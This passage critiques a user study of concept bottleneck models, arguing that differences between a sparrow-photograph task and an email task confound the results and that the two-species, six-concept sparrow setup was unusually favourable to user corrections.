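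The evidence for these conditions is thin because the two tasks differ in several ways. Sparrows are less familiar than emails, their concepts are clearer, and they are shown as pictures instead of text. The sparrow model may also respond better to corrections. Any one of these differences could explain the results. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving birdwatchers and beginners the same photographs, or by using clear and vague concepts for the same emails.

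The sparrow task was also about as favourable to a CBM as a task with real photographs can be. It had only two species and six concepts, and the researchers had checked that every concept was visible in every picture. A model for all 200 species in the dataset would need far more concepts, and some would not be visible in many photographs. A third of the participants left all six boxes untouched, and they would probably not make more corrections if the list had 112.
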